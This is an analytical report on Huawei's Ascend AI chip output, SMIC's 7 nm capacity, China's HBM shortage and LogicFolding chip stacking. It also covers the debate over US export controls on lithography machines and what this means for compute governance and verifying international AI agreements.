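Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, enough for at most about 1.45 million 910Cs at two dies per chip. They put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, made from both TSMC and SMIC dies, and wrote that shipments would have been much lower without the stockpile of TSMC dies. They expected the stockpile to run out by about June 2026. In Epoch AI's newer model, Huawei also uses up its stockpiled wafers in 2026.

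Ascend production now depends on SMIC. Patel and colleagues' conservative estimate of SMIC's total capacity at 7 nm and below was 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They concluded that SMIC would no longer limit Ascend production, because memory would run short first.

The yield figures above give a rough estimate of how much of SMIC's advanced capacity the Ascend 950 would need. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, including about 1.07 million 950s, which need 2.14 million logic dies. At 50 working dies per wafer, SMIC would have to process about 3,600 wafers a month, or 6% of the forecast capacity. In the pessimistic case, where only half of the phone dies work, it would need about 9,400 wafers a month, or 16%. Packaging losses would raise both figures, but SMIC could still supply the Ascend 950 with most of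 its advanced capacity left over.

Reports from the summer of 2026 make SMIC look much more stretched. Liang and Li describe its 7nm capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design ability (*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, 2026). SMIC was using 93.7% of its capacity and raising prices (James, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, 2026). In September, Huawei admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

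These reports don't necessarily contradict Patel and colleagues, whose claim was about Ascend. Huawei could get as many wafers as it has memory for while its smaller rivals wait for the rest. Phone chips also compete for the same lines and, being small, waste less of each wafer. The 93.7% figure is weak evidence either way because it covers SMIC's many older kinds of chip as well as its 7 nm ones. The capacity estimates also deserve some caution, since they are forecasts from 2025.

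More factories may soon make advanced chips. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group because the government told it to. Huawei has been equipping its own factories, and Patel and colleagues cited reports that the combined output of Huawei's factories could exceed SMIC's in 2026. There is no sign yet that this has happened. All of these factories need immersion DUV machines, either imported or from China's new production.

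### LogicFolding

Huawei's longer-term plan for working without EUV is to stack transistors in layers. He Tingbo, who runs its chip business, presented the plan in a keynote on 25 May 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Huawei presents Tau Scaling Law for transistor density and system performance* (2026). The technique, which Huawei calls LogicFolding, splits a block of circuitry across two dies and bonds them face to face, so some signals take a short vertical path instead of a long route across the chip. Shorter wires save energy and allow higher clock speeds.

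Solder bumps, which join the layers in many memory stacks, are too large for this bond, so Huawei uses hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads directly. Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post Moore semiconductor era* gives the requirements as connections less than 2 micrometres apart and an alignment error below half a micrometre. China is fairly well placed to attempt this, because the memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding and Epoch AI finds that export controls don't cover most of the necessary tools.

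The first mass-produced chip with LogicFolding, the Kirin 9050 Pro, appeared in a Huawei phone in September 2026. Huawei says the chip has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million in the previous generation, and that it uses 41% less power and has a 13% higher peak clock speed. But Epoch AI points out that the power saving and the speed gain come from different settings, so a user can't have both at once.

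Huawei gets its figure of 238 million transistors per square millimetre by counting the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reports that the chip consists of two equal dies of about 121 mm². Counting the area of both gives 119 million per square millimetre, less than the 155 million Huawei gives for the older, flat chip. Folding therefore makes the chip more compact but uses more wafer area per transistor, so it does not relieve a shortage of wafers.

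The first product also folds less logic than the name suggests. Photographs of the dies show that one does the calculating and the other mainly holds cache, the chip's fast working memory. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) likewise describes the lower die as mostly cache and input-output circuits. AMD already sells processors with cache stacked on or under the logic. Splitting the logic itself across two layers is harder, and most of that work has yet to be done.

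Stacking layers is much harder in an AI chip than in a phone chip. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 W, while an Ascend draws hundreds, and heat from one layer has to escape through or past the other. Large dies also warp more and are harder to align. TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* (2026) raised doubts about heat and about the software needed to design such chips. Researchers at Peking University have so far built a prototype of that software.

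Yield may be the worst problem, because both dies in a stack have to work. At the defect density Epoch AI assumes, about half of two-die stacks would work at the size of a phone chip, about 12% at 400 mm² and below 2% at 800 mm², before counting bonding failures. Testing the dies first and bonding only good ones can avoid much of this loss. However, Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding relies mostly on machines that bond whole wafers, which inevitably joins some good dies to bad ones.

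Huawei therefore plans to gain experience first with phones, which sell in the tens of millions. The first folded Ascend chip, the 990, is due in 2030, according to Epoch AI's account of Huawei's roadmap. TrendForce reports that stacks of three or more layers would come after that.

Huawei has brought the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027, according to Ma's *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (2026). 李's *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (2026) credits the earlier date to "tau scaling", Huawei's name for reducing delays throughout a computing system. LogicFolding is only one part of tau scaling, so the earlier date doesn't mean that the 960DT has stacked logic.

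Without folding, most of the improvement has to come from more silicon. Huawei wants the Ascend 970 to be four times as fast as the 950, but Epoch AI expects the move from N+3 to N+4 to raise density by only about 20%. Larger dies, more dies per package and better design would have to supply the remaining factor of 3.3. If most of that factor comes from silicon, each Ascend 970 will need around three times as much working logic area as a 950, and that area will have to be made on a more difficult process.

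## How long lithography can limit Chinese AI compute

Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million Ascend chips, compared with 5.9 million AI chips from Nvidia. The gap in computing power is much wider because each Nvidia chip is far more powerful. Huawei's chips provide 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Analysts disagree about how long this gap will last, and about whether tighter export controls would prolong it or only push China to build its own lithography machines sooner.

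### The case for a gap through 2030

Epoch AI's forecast depends mainly on memory. Chinese firms stockpiled roughly 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. To estimate this year's output, Epoch AI worked out how many chips each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
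| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The smuggling figures are the weakest, since Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory. Half of the chips contain no HBM. The 950PR probably uses a cheaper, slower memory. This is fast enough for processing a user's prompt, but it slows down generating the answer, when the chip has to read the model from memory repeatedly.

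For later years, Epoch AI estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. The main supplier is CXMT, which SemiAnalysis expects to raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75% of this output at first and 65% by 2028, as rival Chinese chip designers take more. It adds a small contribution from another memory maker, XMC, and allows five months for a wafer to become a finished chip. On these assumptions, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output of nearly 100 million. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers provided, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be only 11% of Nvidia's.

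In the optimistic case for 2030, China processes 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, which is 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Epoch AI's figures have Nvidia's output roughly doubling each year from 2026 to 2028. If it doubled twice more by 2030, Huawei's output would be 3 to 5% of Nvidia's that year.

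The 1% figure is probably too low as a forecast of Huawei's output, because it leaves out chips without HBM. In 2026, Chinese HBM alone would support about 120,000 H100-equivalents, but the 950PRs add about 375,000 more, which raises the total from 0.5% of Nvidia's output to about 2%. Nvidia's output is also uncertain, because it depends on how much memory each chip carries. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's main chip of 2028, Rubin Ultra, will have 256 GB, though early reports said 1 TB. At 1 TB, the same supply of HBM would equip a quarter as many chips, and Huawei's share would be nearer 4%.

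There is also some historical evidence that the controls caused much of this gap. Allen (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that Huawei launched a 7 nm AI chip in mid-2019, before Nvidia had one, and that SMIC reportedly ordered an EUV machine in April 2018. Huawei then lost access to TSMC, and SMIC never received its machine.

### The case that older machines are the gap in the controls

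The EUV ban doesn't stop China from making AI chips on immersion DUV machines, and ASML has sold it many of them. In *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimate that Chinese firms bought about 90 of the 129 advanced immersion machines that ASML shipped in 2024. Each machine can expose at least 275 wafers an hour, or 2.4 million a year if it never stops. A 7 nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and the dozen or so finest layers need two to four exposures each. Fedasiuk and Torres conclude that one year's purchases could support several million 7 nm-class wafers. They expect China's whole fleet to be capable of printing millions of advanced dies in 2026, including the 1.6 million that Huawei is targeting.

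The wafer figure looks high. At 100 exposures per wafer, 90 machines running without a break would finish about 2.2 million wafers a year, or more if older machines handled the coarse layers. Machines also stop for maintenance, and many make older kinds of chip. But the conclusion about dies still holds by a wide margin. At 50 working dies per wafer, the middle case for a 400 mm² die, Huawei would need only 32,000 wafers to meet its target.

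A die still needs memory and packaging to become an AI chip, and Fedasiuk and Torres list both as separate bottlenecks. They put China's present capacity at 1 to 2% of that of the US-led chip industry, which is compatible with Epoch AI's estimates for today. They worry about how fast production could grow once the other shortages ease.

Just after the news of the Shenzhen prototype, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, published *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025). The paper argues that China's access to DUV machines is a greater threat than the prototype, because China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them and is building the power plants to run them. Existing rules block sales to the whole country only for the most advanced immersion machines. For other DUV machines, the rules block sales only to named companies,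 so any other Chinese company can buy them.

Both think tanks want countrywide limits and an end to servicing. Fedasiuk and Torres would also define the restricted machines by measurable performance, such as overlay accuracy, rather than by what the buyer says it will make.

The MATCH Act would do much of this. It would write existing US controls on chipmaking equipment into law, so that no president could relax them alone, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The bill would also restrict the servicing of machines already in advanced Chinese factories. It names SMIC, CXMT and YMTC among its targets. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. After that, the United States would apply its own through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to foreign goods made with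 American technology. A softened draft from April still restricted ASML's immersion machines throughout China, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Considers Softening Proposed China Chip Tool Bill* (2026).

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that it was about to be added to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Negotiators had weakened the servicing ban to a requirement that ASML get US permission to service restricted machines in China. The effect would depend on how often the administration grants permission, and ChinaTalk describes it as reluctant to tighten chip controls. The Dutch government calls the bill's reach beyond US borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb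 ASML exports unacceptable*).

Even a complete servicing ban might not stop the machines. CNAS expects a ban to degrade China's fleet significantly within a year, but bases this on one expert's remark that ASML has to maintain the machines about every six months. ChinaTalk points out that most of the engineers who do this work in China are Chinese and could continue without ASML. Parts would be harder to replace, although the Chinese firm RSLaser might supply some light sources. If the machines did fail, China would have little to replace them with.

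### The case that controls speed up substitution

In *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argue that the controls have pushed Chinese companies to buy domestic chips and tools, which decades of Chinese industrial policy could not do. The companies had preferred foreign products because they were better, but the risk of losing those supplies gave them their own reason to switch. Chinese toolmakers held 10 to 15% of their home market before the controls tightened, and their share rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025.

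Reuters reported in December 2025 that the Chinese government was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. This gives domestic toolmakers the customers they need in order to improve. But officials reportedly relax the rule for advanced production lines, where Chinese equipment isn't ready.

That exception matters because Chinese toolmakers are furthest behind in lithography. CSIS reports the largest gains in etching and film deposition, where local firms now supply 40% of the market, and thinks the overall gains probably reflect equipment for older chips. The average share can therefore rise without any progress on lithography machines, the only ones SMIC can't replace.

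Allen, who also works at CSIS, disputes the causal claim. The controls clearly made China want domestic equipment more, but that doesn't prove China got it sooner. China came to dominate solar cells and the equipment for making them without any US export controls on that equipment. Allen also notes that in 2019, when no significant US controls applied to YMTC, the company began a campaign to replace American suppliers, with more than 800 people working on it full time.

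Fear of future controls did speed up substitution at YMTC, after the US restricted the telecoms firm ZTE in 2018. But if the motive has existed since then, one more restriction adds little to it. CNAS makes much the same argument against critics of tighter rules.

The substitution argument is stronger for DUV than for EUV. China has had strong reason to build its own EUV machine since 2019, and a further ban would hardly change that. Chinese factories have been able to keep buying DUV machines from ASML, so cutting them off would probably bring better domestic machines sooner. It would also leave China with far fewer machines in the meantime. Aishengna plans about 25 over 2026 and 2027, compared with the roughly 90 that Chinese firms bought from ASML in 2024. For at least the next few years, a ban that held would probably leave China with less capacity overall.

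### When the limit moves from memory to logic

Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead over Huawei, if Huawei has only Chinese HBM, into two factors that multiply.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | About 200 times | About 100 times |

Memory is the larger problem now, but per-chip performance will be about as large a problem by 2028. Lithography explains only part of the performance gap. TSMC's processes are about twice as dense as SMIC's, and the rest of the gap comes from package size, chip design and the amount of memory on each chip.

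A rough calculation suggests that making 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 would take fewer than 6,000 wafers a month, a small part of SMIC's expected capacity. An Ascend 950 uses about 800 mm² of logic to provide half an H100-equivalent, so one H100-equivalent takes about 1,600 mm². If N+4 raises density by 20% and nothing else improves, that falls to about 1,330 mm². The calculation also assumes that each wafer yields 50 working dies of 400 mm², enough for about 15 H100-equivalents.

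In the optimistic 2030 case, by contrast, making 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents would take about 67,000 to 100,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis forecast capacity of 80,000 wafers a month for 2027, but that has to serve all of SMIC's customers for advanced chips. With the pessimistic yields, the requirement would be more than 2.5 times as high, though better chip design would reduce it.

If Chinese memory production grows as fast as the optimists expect, logic could become the limit around 2030. The number of DUV machines and the yield SMIC gets from them would then largely determine how much AI compute China can make. If memory production grows more slowly, the HBM shortage will last longer. Memory makers also need lithography to print their wafers, which is one reason it matters that the MATCH Act names CXMT.

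### Training one model and running an industry

Whether 1% or 4% of Nvidia's output is enough depends on what the chips are for. One possible use is a training run of 10^26 operations. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, and a well-run cluster can reasonably be assumed to achieve 40% of that.

10^26 / (0.4 × 989 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

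In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 29 days on 100,000 H100s, about 24 days on the chips that Chinese HBM alone could support this year, and just over three days on Huawei's entire 2026 output. A production gap of 25 to 1 doesn't by itself stop a Chinese company from training a model on that scale.

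The 40% may be too high for the Ascends. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. But at 20%, the times only double. Unreliable software and networks could stop a run even with enough chips.

The gap probably restricts other uses of compute more than the final run. Working for a full year at 40%, Huawei's 2026 output could supply about 110 runs of this size and Nvidia's about 2,900. Each total also has to cover experiments, failed runs and service to users. A small final run can also depend on a great deal of earlier research, and in its post Anthropic calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

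Chinese executives describe the shortage in similar terms. Allen quotes Wang Qi of Tencent's cloud business, who called limited computing resources the most severe problem and expected tighter controls to widen the gap in AI adoption. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company lacked chips, not money.

China's absolute amount of compute therefore matters most for whether it can train a particular model. The ratio matters more for how fast its companies can improve their models and how many customers they can serve. The production gap is more useful to a government that wants to preserve a lead in research or market share than to one that wants to keep a specific dangerous capability out of China's reach.

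Huawei's output is also only part of the compute available to Chinese companies. Epoch AI attributes about 80% of China's domestic production to Huawei. Chinese companies also use imported and smuggled Nvidia chips and rent others in foreign data centres, and none of these chips depend on Chinese lithography.

### What other governments could still control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Governments can detect large clusters, count chips and use supply chain chokepoints to deny access to chips. A separate Chinese supply chain would remove the ability to deny access and make counting much harder. Large data centres would still be difficult to hide, but detecting one doesn't show what its chips are computing.

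Export licences for finished chips already give the United States somewhat less influence over China, because China is trying to rely less on American chips. Washington still allows sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, but CSIS reports that Beijing encourages companies to avoid American chips unless they absolutely need them. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s there.

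Chip tracking has a similar weakness. The Chip Security Act, which is due to become part of the same defence bill, would lead to location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips shipped from the United States. That could expose smuggling of Nvidia chips, but it would not cover Huawei's Ascend chips, whether Huawei installed them in China or sold them abroad.

An international agreement to limit large training runs would need checks that all sides trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Much of the technology still has to be built and tested. For chips made by allied suppliers, governments could compare data centres' declarations with the records of TSMC and the three main HBM makers. For Huawei's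 Ascend chips, they would need production figures from SMIC and Huawei, and some way to check those figures inside Chinese factories.

If Huawei concealed 5% of its 2026 output, the hidden 44,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 66 days, again at 40% utilisation. An agreement banning runs of that size would therefore need a very accurate count of chips, or monitoring of the data centres.

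For compute governance, when China builds a good DUV machine may matter more than when it builds an EUV one. While SMIC and CXMT rely on ASML's machines and parts, foreign governments can withhold access to them or trade it for concessions. They could, for example, allow servicing only if a factory reported how many wafers its machines exposed, though China might refuse. Once China's own immersion machines and HBM are good enough, perhaps in the early 2030s, most of that leverage disappears. China could then make AI chips without foreign permission, even if it made fewer and less efficient ones than EUV would allow, and outsiders could count them reliably only with China's consent.
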